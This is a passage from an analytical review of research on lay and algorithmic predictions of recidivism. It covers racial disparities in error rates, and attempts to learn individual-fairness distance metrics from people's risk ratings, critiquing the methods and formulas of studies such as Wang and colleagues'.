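The formula's assumption of independent mistakes explains much of the shortfall. The researchers measured how often pairs of decision-makers agreed beyond chance. In five of their six datasets, which also covered skin cancer, faked videos and geopolitical forecasts, people agreed more with one another than with the machine. Rearrest was the exception, as participants agreed slightly more with the regression than with other participants. That is what one would expect if each participant were roughly applying a formula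 based on age and record, with some personal inconsistency added. (Averaging over 20 people removes most of the inconsistency, which is why the two human scores of Tan and colleagues could still correlate at 0.93.)

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tiebreaker rule with the more usual arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's prediction and then decides. It uses data from the Pennsylvania experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, on the 271 participants who made their own prediction, then saw the model's and could change their minds. Over 1,983 profiles, the rule was 5.8 points more accurate than the advised participants (95% interval 4.6 to 7.1), and it needed a second person in 38% of cases. The rule helped mostly when the first person was a weak predictor. It was 11.5 points better than advice for the least accurate third of people, but only 0.4 points better for the most accurate third,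 a difference that could easily be chance.

The rule's advantage comes from how people treat advice. Across all ten datasets in the paper, people whose first answer conflicted with a correct machine prediction adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. The second person was worse at resisting wrong predictions, rejecting them 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. But the machines were right more often than not, so the rule performed better overall. Its gain comes largely from making more use of the machine, so the result is not evidence that lay participants know something about defendants that the machine's predictions don't reflect.

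### Error rates for black and white defendants

Dressel and Farid's participants, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white defendants. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reported that both had a false positive rate near 40% for black defendants and below 30% for white defendants.

Two later papers recalculated the error rates from the same answers. Tan and colleagues reported the accuracy of groups of 20 and of COMPAS separately for defendants with and without a new arrest, and subtracting each figure from 100% gives the error rate. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues, 2020) calculated the rates for individual participants who did not know the defendant's race.

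| | False positive rate, black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, black | False negative rate, white |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 39% | 31% | 26% | 40% |
| Groups of 20, race hidden | 45% | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| Groups of 20, race shown | 41% | 32% | 30% | 41% |
| Individuals, race hidden | 47% | 31% | 31% | 43% |

Every row has the pattern that ProPublica found in COMPAS, with more false positives for black defendants and more false negatives for white ones.

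In the table, the gap in false positives shrinks from 20 points to 9 when participants are told the defendant's race, but this is probably due to chance. Dressel and Farid found no significant effect of showing race, and different people took part in the two waves. Tan and colleagues also found that the underlying scores shifted slightly in the opposite direction. When participants knew the race, their scores fell by about 0.16 points out of 10 for white defendants and rose by about 0.14 for everyone else.

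### Why hiding race leaves the gap

Participants can produce this pattern without knowing or guessing anyone's race. Suppose they all predict a new arrest for anyone with at least two earlier crimes. If 45% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants who are not arrested again have such a record, those percentages are the false positive rates. Removing race from the vignette would not change them, because the rule does not use race.

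In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel gave essentially this explanation, saying that black people in the United States are more likely to have earlier crimes on their record. Farid called such facts proxies for race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that age is linked to race too, because black defendants tend to be younger. So criminal record and age, the two facts that most influence both COMPAS and the participants, each carry some information about race.

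Mallari and colleagues report that 57% of the black defendants in the sample of 1,000 were rearrested, compared with 37% of the white defendants. Given these base rates and the individual error rates in the table, a "yes" was correct about 66% of the time for black defendants and 52% for white defendants. By ProPublica's standard, the participants were unfair to black defendants. Northpointe's standard requires a prediction to mean the same thing for each group, and by that standard they were unfair to white defendants, whose risk they overstated more.

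Researchers could try to avoid the problem by using a balanced sample, in which half of each racial group had a new arrest. In a 2020 experiment with lay participants, Biswas and colleagues studied balanced data and in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this experiment and Dressel and Farid's for the conclusion that lay predictions are sometimes as fair as an algorithm's and sometimes less fair.

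Balancing would not by itself close the gap in false positives. The false positive rate covers only defendants without a new arrest, and if researchers draw them at random within each racial group, their ages and records will be much the same as before. Participants who judged them in the same way would still have false positive rates of about 47% for black defendants and 31% for white ones. But a "yes" would now be right about 60% of the time for black defendants and 65% for white ones, whereas before it was right more often for black defendants. Whether lay judgements are found to be calibrated therefore depends on how the researchers chose the defendants.

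### Making race more visible

The race label in Dressel and Farid's second wave was one word in a paragraph, and some participants may have skimmed past it. Mallari and colleagues tested whether a more prominent cue would matter. They first repeated the version without race and got similar error rates. Then they recruited 1,600 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them equally among four versions: no information about race, a label, a photo, or both. The photos came from a research collection of faces and matched each defendant's recorded age, race and sex. Participants learned only afterwards that the photos did not show the real defendants. Unlike Dressel and Farid, Mallari and colleagues gave participants no feedback on their answers.

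Participants predicted a new crime for 54.7% of defendants without race information, 55.1% with the race label, 54.8% with the photo and 53.1% with both. The drop with both cues came from women, whose predictions of a new crime for black defendants fell from 63.3% to 59.2%. Across all participants, the false positive rate for black defendants fell from 48.6% to 44.7%, and the false negative rate rose from 28.3% to 30.0%. Accuracy hardly changed. Mallari and colleagues had expected more prominent cues to make predictions about black defendants harsher, but found the opposite.

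The statistical evidence for this result is weaker than it appears. The reported test statistic is about what the four percentages would give if all 80,000 answers were independent. But each participant gave 50 answers, and some people say "yes" much more readily than others, so a difference of 1.6 points between groups of 400 people could easily arise by chance.

The second study had a better design for isolating race. Another 1,600 participants each judged 20 profiles in three versions, mixed together in a session of 60 vignettes. One version presented the defendant as black, with a label and photo, one presented the defendant as white, and one gave no race and showed an "Image Unavailable" icon. Everything else stayed the same, so a difference between judgements of the black and white versions could not come from the defendants' records.

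Participants predicted a new crime for 55.0% of profiles with a white defendant, 54.0% with a black defendant and 53.4% with no race given. The false positive rates were 45.3%, 44.2% and 43.3%, respectively. The difference again came from women's answers and was clearest for female defendants. It was in the same direction as in the first study, but was only about one percentage point. When participants judged the same profile again, they gave the same answer only about 75% of the time.

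The version without race produced more predictions of a new crime than the label and photo together in the first study, but the fewest in the second. Mallari and colleagues suggest that the photos may have made participants more aware that they were judging people, and that this awareness carried over to the vignettes without photos. The icon itself may also have affected answers. Either way, hiding race does not create a neutral baseline, because what appears in its place can matter about as much as race does.

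These effects are much smaller than the gap produced by the rest of the profile, so adding or removing a race label changes only a small part of the disparity. In the first study, even participants who had no race information had false positive rates of 48.6% for black defendants and 37.8% for white defendants.

### Race and a tool's advice

Race may matter more when people can see a tool's prediction. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied this with 554 Mechanical Turk participants and a different set of defendants. These were 47,141 black and white felony defendants, drawn from federal data on large American counties, whom courts had released before trial. The task was to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date, which happened in 29.8% of cases.

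Green and Chen built their own risk tool from five facts about each defendant, leaving out race and gender. It was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.67, similar to tools in actual use. Each participant read 25 vignettes, which did state race and gender, and estimated the risk in steps of 10 percentage points. A random half or so of the participants also saw the tool's prediction. Because both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, the researchers could measure the tool's influence on predictions about each defendant:

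influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where r is the tool's prediction, c is the average estimate from participants who did not see it, and t is the average from those who did. If participants estimate 40% on their own, the tool predicts 60%, and participants who see this estimate 50%, the influence is 0.5. They have moved halfway.

When the tool's prediction was higher than the risk participants would otherwise have given, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to go above the tool's prediction when the defendant was black. Both figures are relative, so if the influence were 0.50 for white defendants, it would be 0.63 for black defendants.

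The experiment used real profiles with each defendant's actual race, so it separates race from the rest of the record less cleanly than the swapped profiles of Mallari and colleagues do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that seeing the tool's predictions reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, and that the unequal effect concerned those at high risk. Still, a tool that passes a calibration test on its own can contribute to unequal predictions once people use it. Researchers who want lay judgements as an independent check should therefore collect them before participants see any score.

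### Using unequal ratings as the yardstick

Lay ratings bring their own racial disparity into an audit even when participants don't see a tool's score. Suppose an auditor measures the distance between two defendants as the difference between their shares of "yes" answers, and allows a tool's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, to differ by no more than that distance. Among defendants with no new arrest, Dressel and Farid's participants answered "yes" 47% of the time for black defendants and 31% of the time for white ones. A tool that used these shares as its scores would pass the audit for every pair, but it would score the black defendants in this group 0.16 higher on average than the white ones. The audit would therefore miss a disparity very close to the one ProPublica objected to in COMPAS.

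An attempt to reduce the disparity could fail by the same measure. If participants gave the same share of "yes" answers about a black defendant and a white defendant, the distance between the two is zero, so their scores have to be equal. If the tool's developers lowered scores for black defendants to reduce their false positive rate, this pair would not meet that requirement.

These results could arise even if the participants were not prejudiced. Someone who considers a long record a legitimate reason for a high score could accept the 16-point difference, although the participants were predicting crimes and did not say whether they accepted it. Lay judgements are a problematic standard for an auditor because they have so much in common with the tool. Comparing the two may show where they weigh a record differently, as with the defendants who had no earlier crimes but received high COMPAS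 scores. But if heavy policing has lengthened some people's records, both the tool and the participants will tend to rate those people as riskier, and their agreement will look like evidence that the tool is fair.

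## How can risk ratings be turned into a measure of which defendants are alike?

The gap between two defendants' shares of "yes" answers is a kind of distance, but it exists only for defendants whom people have judged. To cover everyone a tool scores, researchers can use those judgements to learn a formula that calculates a distance from the recorded facts about any two defendants. Wang and colleagues made the first direct attempt to do this with people's ratings of recidivism risk.

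### Twenty people who had served on juries

Wang and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 29 people in the United States who said they had served on a jury. Each participant read the same 200 vignettes in random order, written in Dressel and Farid's format. The defendants had roughly the same demographic make-up as those in the full Broward file. For each defendant, participants rated the risk of a new crime, said whether they would grant bail, and rated their confidence in that bail decision.

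The risk question had five options because earlier research had found that people take longer to answer on a ten-point scale. The options ran from most unlikely to most likely, with "neither" in the middle. Even with five options, the survey took 71 minutes on average. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers excluded nine people who had failed attention checks or finished too quickly, leaving 20.

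If "neither" counts as a prediction of no new crime, these 20 people were right 62.4% of the time on average. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers are of good quality, because it is close to the accuracy of Dressel and Farid's participants and to the 60.2% in a 2019 study of the same task by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. The accuracy suggests that people read the vignettes, since predicting "no" for everyone in the full file would be right only 55% of the time. But we can infer little from it about whether the 20 shared an idea of which defendants are alike.

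Participants' answers about bail suggest that they differed considerably on how to treat people. The table shows how often participants would have granted bail to defendants at each risk rating they gave.

| Risk rating | Average of participants | Strictest participant | Most lenient participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
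| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Most likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

On average, participants granted bail much less often as the rating rose, so the ratings are related to treatment. Participants also nearly agreed about the defendants they considered safest. But among the defendants they rated most likely to reoffend, at least one participant would have released nobody, and another would have released 76.5%. Some of this spread could come from small numbers, since 13 releases out of 17 would give 76.5%. Small numbers are a less likely explanation for the 95.6% in the row above, because that percentage requires at least 45 defendants. That participant regularly granted bail to defendants he or she expected to reoffend.

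The predictions that Wang and colleagues class as confident were right 64.9% of the time, and the others 61.9%. They single out three participants for whom the difference was much larger, including one with 82.8% against 59.4%. But these three were selected from 20, and judging by the percentages, the best of them gave only 35 confident answers, 29 of which were right. The confidence question was also about bail, so it only indirectly measures how sure participants were about the risk of a new crime.

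Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, in *LearnFairMetric Empirical*, their description of the published data, explain that they used the risk ratings to learn the distance and the bail answers as a sanity check. (Anyone reusing the file should count the defendants first. The description gives it 153 columns, with seven for each defendant, which leaves room for about 20 defendants, not 200.)

### A distance with adjustable weights

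Suppose a file records only two facts about each defendant, age in decades and the number of earlier crimes. Write Δa and Δc for the differences between two defendants on these facts. The ordinary straight-line distance, called Euclidean, is

d = √(Δa² + Δc²).

Here a ten-year age difference counts as much as one earlier crime because of the units. If the file recorded age in years, the same difference would count as much as ten earlier crimes.

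A Mahalanobis distance makes the weights adjustable. In general form it is

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)),

where x and x′ are the two defendants' lists of features and M is a matrix, a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each feature. With two features, the formula becomes

d = √(p·Δa² + 2q·Δa·Δc + r·Δc²).

The numbers p and r are the weights on age and earlier crimes, and q is the weight on the two in combination. The next table shows the distance between a 30-year-old with four earlier crimes and each of four invented defendants, for three choices of weights.

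| Other defendant | p = 1, q = 0, r = 1 (Euclidean) | p = 1, q = 0, r = 0.25 | p = 1, q = −0.5, r = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age 50, four earlier crimes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Age 30, seven earlier crimes | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Age 50, seven earlier crimes | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Age 50, one earlier crime | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Lowering r makes three extra crimes matter less than 20 extra years. A negative q lets greater age offset a longer record, so the 50-year-old with seven earlier crimes ends up very close to the 30-year-old with four. Someone might weigh things this way if they thought a long record was less worrying in an older person. The 50-year-old with one earlier crime moves further from the 30-year-old, because being older and having fewer earlier crimes both lower the risk.

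The only restriction on M is that it must be positive semidefinite, which means that the sum under the square root is never negative for any two people. Two different people can still be at distance zero. For example, with the weights in the last column, a 40-year-old with six earlier crimes is at distance zero from the 30-year-old with four.

Euclidean distance is the special case in which M has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) explains that the original distance of 1936 instead used the inverse of the features' covariance matrix (the precision matrix). This matrix reduces the weight of features that vary widely and avoids counting the same information twice when two features are correlated. Neither matrix depends on anyone's opinion of the defendants, so both are natural baselines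 for a distance learned from people.

*metric-learn* (de Vazelhes, Carey and colleagues, 2019) describes any Mahalanobis distance as the Euclidean distance after a linear transformation of the features. The transformation can stretch the space in some directions and shrink or flatten it in others. Learning M means finding the transformation that puts people who should be alike close together.

Such a transformation treats every part of a scale alike. The formula uses only the differences between defendants, so the step from no earlier crimes to one counts as much as the step from ten to eleven. Dressel and Farid's participants seem to have given special credit for a clean record, and no choice of M can reproduce that unless the researcher adds "no earlier crimes" as a separate feature. Bellet and colleagues note that more flexible distances are harder to fit and more likely to pick up accidental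 patterns. With only 200 rated defendants, the simpler form is a reasonable choice.

### Three ways to fit the matrix

Finding M from examples is called metric learning. Wang and colleagues tried three established methods, all available in the open-source package by de Vazelhes and colleagues. The methods differ mainly in the form of example they require, and therefore in how much of the information in a five-point rating they can use.

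The first method, large margin nearest neighbor (LMNN), comes from Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul (2005), in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*. It needs one class label for each person. For every defendant i, it picks a few nearby defendants with the same label, using Euclidean distance. It then adjusts M to bring these neighbours closer and to keep defendants with other labels further away. If j is one of the chosen neighbours and k has a different label, the aim is

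d²(i, k) ≥ d²(i, j) + 1,

and M incurs a penalty for any shortfall. Wang and colleagues used the rating as the label, which discards the order of the ratings. Defendants rated 4 and 5 simply belong to different classes, just like defendants rated 1 and 5. The initial choice of neighbours can also cause trouble. Bellet and colleagues warn that LMNN is very sensitive to how well Euclidean distance picks them.

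*Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information* (Xing, Jordan and colleagues, 2002) presents Mahalanobis metric for clustering (MMC), a method meant to let users show a program what they mean by "similar" by giving it examples. The user supplies a list of similar pairs and a list of dissimilar pairs. MMC then chooses a distance measure that makes the total distance across the dissimilar pairs as large as possible while keeping the total squared distance across the similar pairs at or below 1.

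Wang and colleagues had no such lists, because they hadn't asked anyone which defendants were similar. They counted two defendants with the same rating as a similar pair and two with different ratings as a dissimilar pair. This again discards the order of the ratings. A pair rated 4 and 5 goes into the same list as a pair rated 1 and 5, and the method is meant to push the defendants in each pair apart.

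The remaining method, least squared-residual metric learning (LSML), uses comparisons between distances. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2012), in *Metric Learning From Relative Comparisons by Minimizing Squared Residual*, observed that an expert can often tell which of two objects is closer to a third without being able to say how close either is. The triplet comparison d(a, b) < d(a, c) means that a is more similar to b than to c. If M satisfies the comparison, the penalty is zero. Otherwise it is the square of the excess, so if d(a, b) is 1.2 and d(a, c) is 1.0, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. LSML looks for the M that minimizes the sum of these penalties and another that grows as M moves away from a starting matrix.

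Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of the second penalty to 0.01 so that the comparisons would count for more. They also used a random sample of the possible triplets, because the full number grows with the cube of the number of defendants. Sampling was probably harmless, since Liu and colleagues found in tests on standard datasets that results improved little beyond a fairly small number of comparisons when there were 16 features or fewer.

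LSML can also use data on the roughly 7,000 Broward defendants whom nobody in the study rated. Including them made little difference, and the published results exclude them.

LSML keeps the order of the ratings but loses most of their spacing. Ratings of 2, 3 and 5 produce the same comparison as ratings of 2, 3 and 4.

In all three methods, the ratings do not establish what a distance of, say, 0.5 means. Multiplying every number in M by four doubles every distance but leaves every triplet comparison unchanged. The scale comes from the starting matrix in LSML, the margin of 1 in LMNN and the limit of 1 in MMC, all of which are technical conventions. An auditor with one of these matrices would still need another source for L, the permitted score gap per unit of distance.

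### Building triplets from ratings

If a participant rates defendant a at 2, b at 3 and c at 5, Wang and colleagues infer that the participant considers a more similar to b than to c, because a's rating is one point from b's and three points from c's. LMNN and MMC would use only the fact that the three ratings differ.

The paper prints the rule for choosing triplets as

S(a) ≤ S(b) + σ < S(c),

where S is the rating and σ is a minimum gap between b and c, meant to keep out comparisons based on trivial differences. With σ = 0 the rule works. With σ = 2, read literally, it admits ratings of 3, 1 and 4 for a, b and c, because 3 ≤ 1 + 2 < 4. The rule would then require a to be closer to b, two points away, than to c, only one point away. The intended rule was presumably S(a) ≤ S(b) together with S(b) + σ < S(c), which excludes this case.

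Even the intended rule leaves out usable comparisons. The participant who rated a, b and c as 2, 3 and 5 also implied that c is closer to b, two points away, than to a, three points away. The rule never produces this triplet because it requires the defendant being compared with the other two to have the lowest rating or tie for it.

Triplets derived from one person's ratings can never contradict each other, because the ratings are points on a line with definite gaps between them. Even someone who clicked at random through all 200 vignettes would produce a consistent set. Researchers can test whether people's answers are consistent by asking them for the comparisons directly, as Ilvento (2019) proposed in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*. A newer method by Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, allows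 for mistaken answers.

### How well the distances predicted ratings

Wang and colleagues fitted each matrix to 140 of the 200 defendants and tested it on the other 60. They did this for ten random splits and averaged the results. The main measure was the share of triplets among the test defendants that a distance violated. Lower is better, and a random ordering would score about 0.5.

The printed formula for this measure has the subtraction the wrong way round. It applies a step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, to d(a, c) − d(a, b). That difference is positive when a is closer to b, as it should be, so the formula counts the triplets that a distance gets right. The correct version is

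share violated = (1 / number of triplets) × Σ H(d(a, b) − d(a, c)),

where H is the step function. Liu and colleagues have the subtraction in this order in their own penalty. The experiments almost certainly did too. If the published figures were shares of satisfied triplets, every distance in the study would have done worse than guessing.

A second test used the distances to predict ratings. For each test defendant, the researchers found the five nearest rated defendants and averaged their ratings, giving closer neighbours more weight. For example, suppose there were only two neighbours, one rated 4 at distance 1 and one rated 1 at distance 2. The first would count double, and the predicted rating would be 3. The researchers then compared the predictions with the real ratings, using both absolute and squared errors.

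The three learned distances violated far fewer triplets than the Euclidean and precision baselines on the participants' ratings. They predicted ratings only slightly better than the baselines, and about as well as each other. The similarity between the methods surprised Wang and colleagues, who suggest that the advantage over the baselines was small because people's absolute ratings fluctuate.

The text does not specify whether the researchers fitted a separate matrix for each participant or one for all 20. The difference would matter to an auditor because a separate matrix represents one person's habits, while a shared one averages over people whose bail answers suggest they would treat the same defendant very differently.

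Wang and colleagues also tried LSML on COMPAS scores instead of human ratings, since everyone in the file has a COMPAS score. The next table gives the share of violated triplets. Each row uses a different minimum gap σ for the test triplets, and the last two columns use different minimum gaps for the training triplets.

| Minimum gap in the test | Euclidean | LSML, trained with σ = 0 | LSML, trained with σ = 2 |
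| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 ± 0.037 | 0.39 ± 0.041 | 0.38 ± 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.40 ± 0.027 | 0.39 ± 0.032 | 0.37 ± 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.35 ± 0.031 | 0.31 ± 0.045 | 0.30 ± 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.31 ± 0.033 | 0.29 ± 0.060 | 0.29 ± 0.060 |

The learned distances reduce the error by between 0.01 and 0.05 compared with the Euclidean distance, at best from 35% of triplets wrong to 30%. This doesn't support Wang and colleagues' claim that their distances are better "by a large margin". The figures after the ± signs, presumably standard deviations over the splits, are between about 0.03 and 0.06. An average over ten splits is steadier than a single result, so a gap of 0.05 may well be real, but a gap of 0.01 could easily be chance. Reporting how often the learned distance had the lower error on the same split would have helped to show whether the improvements are real.

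The experiments probably used the intended triplet rule, with the mistake only in the paper's text. On a ten-point scale, the rule as printed admits 140 combinations of three scores when the minimum gap, σ, is 2, and seven of them (5%) contradict the intended order. The proportion rises to 18% when σ is 4 and 33% when σ is 6. If the experiments had used the printed rule, violations should have become more common as σ grew, even for a good distance. In the table, they became rarer.

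The COMPAS results are a useful check on the method, but they contain no human judgement, and COMPAS would automatically pass an audit based on its own scores.

### Predicting ratings is not the same as being fair

A similar circularity affects distances learned from people's ratings. In the two-feature example, each distance in the last column is the difference between two defendants' values on a simple risk score, which is half the number of earlier crimes minus age in decades. The 30-year-old with four earlier crimes scores −1 and the 50-year-old with seven scores −1.5, so the distance between them is 0.5. If a participant's ratings followed a score like this one, the matrix that produces these distances would satisfy every triplet built from those ratings. The ideal distance under the triplet test is therefore just the difference between two predicted risk ratings.

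An ordinary regression that predicts the ratings would yield such a distance directly, and it would have been a more demanding baseline. The Euclidean and precision distances do not use the ratings. The learned distance's better performance shows that participants' ratings depend on the recorded facts in a regular way, which holds for other defendants too. This matters because a distance that could not predict held-out ratings would be useless for the 7,000 defendants whom nobody rated. But a distance learned from prejudiced ratings would do equally well on this test, provided the prejudice was regular. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not provide a way to learn a distance that satisfies individual fairness, and they offer their study as a tool for understanding human judgements.

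One way to remove part of the circularity is to collect direct judgements of similarity instead of risk ratings. Shah fitted Mahalanobis matrices to judgements of whether two COMPAS profiles were similar, with ten annotators and 500 pairs for each of two groups of defendants, black and white. The annotators did not see race. The resulting matrix summarises judgements of similarity itself, but it is still tied to the features used to fit it. For a later comparison of training methods, Shah replaced two of these features, sex and the degree of the charge, with two COMPAS scores, and notes that the matrices lose their original meaning in that comparison.

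In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) trained models to give similar outputs to people whom a learned distance placed close together. They found that gender and racial bias had fallen.

One of their two methods begins with groups of examples that ought to count as comparable although they differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. It finds the directions in which the members of a group differ most and removes these from the distance. The other uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. If d is the squared distance between two people, it assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is

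2 / (1 + exp(d)),

which is 1 when d is 0 and about 0.54 when d is 1. It then looks for the matrix that makes the labels people actually gave most likely.

In the first method, someone has to decide in advance which differences are irrelevant, so that person supplies the view of fairness and the data only help to apply it. Mukherjee and colleagues think this can work because, in many fields, people agree more than they disagree about what is fair. The 20 former jurors' answers give some reason to doubt this for bail, at least where defendants seem likely to reoffend.

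Researchers can also test a distance against people's views on fairness without training a model. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if two defendants are alike, people should object when a tool labels one low risk and the other high risk, so every vote that the difference is fair counts against the rule that called the two similar. They chose 14 closely matched pairs from Maryland court records and showed them to 234 people, some of whom also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

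Among participants who saw only the charge and criminal history, 54% of the votes were that the different labels were fair. The matching rule failed more often than not, even though the paired defendants had similar records. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests and a non-felony charge for a violent offence, and the main difference was that one had one previous conviction and the other had two. Perhaps some voters thought a second conviction justified a higher label. A distance learned from risk ratings could be tested the same way, using pairs of defendants who are close by that measure but receive very different scores from a tool. Wang and colleagues, however, did not ask their participants to judge any pairs.

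## Does a rating of risk express a view about fairness?

Wang and colleagues assume that people's risk ratings encode the standard of fairness those people hold. They call this an intuition and do not test it, but the distances they learned depend on it.

A rating of risk may express a view about fairness, because people estimating a stranger's risk may leave out facts that they think should not count. Someone who objects to holding juvenile arrests against an adult might ignore that line of the vignette, and the rating would then reflect a moral view. Mallari and colleagues may have seen something similar in their first study, where women predicted fewer new crimes by black defendants when a label and photo made race more visible, although the evidence for that effect is weak.

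Ratings are also easier to obtain. Wang and colleagues accept that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones, but point out that absolute judgements often exist already. A recommendation system, for example, has records of which films people clicked on, but not of which of two films they would have preferred. A court might have years of officers' risk ratings on file but no comparisons. The availability of ratings is a good reason to hope the assumption is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

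One could also argue that only risk should matter to a risk tool, so two defendants are alike exactly when their risks are equal. On that view there is little reason to ask laypeople, because a regression on rearrest data estimates risk at least as well as they do and covers every defendant in the file. Lay ratings are worth collecting for a fairness audit only if they contain something besides an estimate of risk and the auditor can tell what it is.

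### One number, several ingredients

A simple model of a risk rating is

rating = estimated risk + prejudice − moral discount + noise.

The moral discount is the amount by which a rater lowers a risk rating because the rater thinks some fact, though predictive, should not count against the defendant. The auditor sees only the final rating, not the discount.

Suppose Ruth and Sam rate two defendants' risk of reoffending on a five-point scale. X is 19 and has two earlier arrests, and Y is 45 and has five.

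| | Estimated risk of X | Discount for X's youth | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sam | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Ruth thinks X and Y are equally likely to reoffend. Sam thinks X is more likely to, but takes a point off X's risk rating because he believes a 19-year-old deserves some allowance. Both raters give X and Y the same rating, so the distance between X and Y is zero in both cases.

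Suppose a tool gives X a higher score than Y, and new data show that people like X do get arrested more often. Ruth would raise her rating of X and accept the tool's score. Sam already believed that people like X get arrested more often, and he would still object to the score. Only Sam's rating expressed a view about fairness, but it was the same as Ruth's. A prejudiced rater could also give X a 3, by estimating the risk at 2 and adding a point out of dislike for young men.

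Asking Sam to rate more defendants would not separate his estimate of risk from his allowance for youth. Suppose his estimate falls by 0.5 points with each decade of a defendant's age, while the amount he subtracts for youth shrinks by 0.3. His ratings then fall by 0.2 points per decade. With 200 ratings, a researcher could measure the 0.2 quite precisely, but would get the same figure from someone who thinks risk falls by only 0.2 points per decade and makes no allowance for youth.

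Noise is easier to deal with, because slips differ from one occasion to the next and tend to average out. There is a lot of it, though. When Mallari and colleagues had people judge the same profile again, their answers agreed 75% of the time, which is roughly what would happen if each answer had a 15% chance of differing from the person's usual one (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). Prejudice and moral discounts don't average out, because a person applies them consistently.

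Researchers ask participants to predict reoffending, and many pay extra for correct predictions, which discourages participants from lowering a rating for moral reasons. Participants who follow the instructions should leave their moral views out, so the assumption that ratings express views about fairness best fits those who don't fully follow them.

### What a single scale cannot express

Even a rating free of prejudice and noise would be too simple to express some views about fairness. Measuring the distance between two defendants by the gap between their ratings can misrepresent the rater's views in two ways.

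A rater gives a 4 to both a man charged with shoplifting and a man charged with beating his partner, because both seem likely to commit another crime. The distance between the ratings is zero, so an audit would require the tool to treat the men the same. But the rater may think comparing them makes no sense, because the crimes they seem likely to commit are so different.

A rater may believe that two people pose different risks but should be treated the same. For example, a 20-year-old and a 50-year-old face the same minor charge, and neither has a record. The rater gives the 20-year-old a 4 and the 50-year-old a 2, but believes that a court should release any first-time defendant on such a charge. The distance between the ratings is 2, so the audit would allow the tool to treat the two defendants differently. The rater could reduce the distance to zero only by misstating one of the risks.

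A single scale also restricts how three people can relate to each other. If A and B are one point apart, and B and C are one point apart, then A and C must be zero or two points apart, so a rater cannot indicate that all three differ equally from each other. Combining the scales of several raters removes this restriction, but the combined distance between the two first-time defendants will still be above zero if every rater thinks the 20-year-old is the greater risk.

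Participants in Wang and colleagues' study differed widely in how often they granted bail to defendants with the same rating, so they evidently did not think a rating was enough to decide how to treat someone.

### Which facts people think a tool may use

If people judged fairness purely by predictive value, they would approve of using any fact that helps to predict crime. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) examined whether they do. Three of its four authors later worked on the study by Wang and colleagues.

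They surveyed 196 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people recruited to resemble the US population. Participants read that judges in Broward County used a program to help decide on bail, and that the program considered certain information. They rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, on a seven-point scale. The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' answers. The remaining answers in each row were neutral.

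| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
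| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The sample recruited to resemble the population ranked the ten similarly but agreed less among themselves.

To find out why, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked participants to rate each kind of information on eight properties, including relevance to the decision, privacy, and whether a person can change it by choice. A statistical model using these ratings correctly predicted whether a participant would call the information fair to use 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk sample.

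Relevance had by far the largest effect. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgement by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance to 71%. Other properties had their own effects, including whether using the information could cause a vicious cycle. For example, giving longer sentences to people whose friends have records could leave more people with friends who have records. Going from the bottom to the top of the vicious cycle scale, with everything else unchanged, would lower a 50% chance of "fair" to 26%. The same change on the scale for choice would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

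This partly supports Wang and colleagues, since people's views on fairness depend heavily on what they consider relevant. But "relevant for making this decision" isn't quite the same as "predictive". Someone might call school grades irrelevant to bail because using them seems wrong, even if grades help to predict crime.

The survey is also less relevant to the vignettes than the table suggests. Dressel and Farid's vignettes, whose format Wang and colleagues used, contain only two of the survey's ten kinds of information, the current charge and the defendant's own record, and nearly everyone considers both fair to use. The vignettes also contain age and sex, which the survey did not cover.

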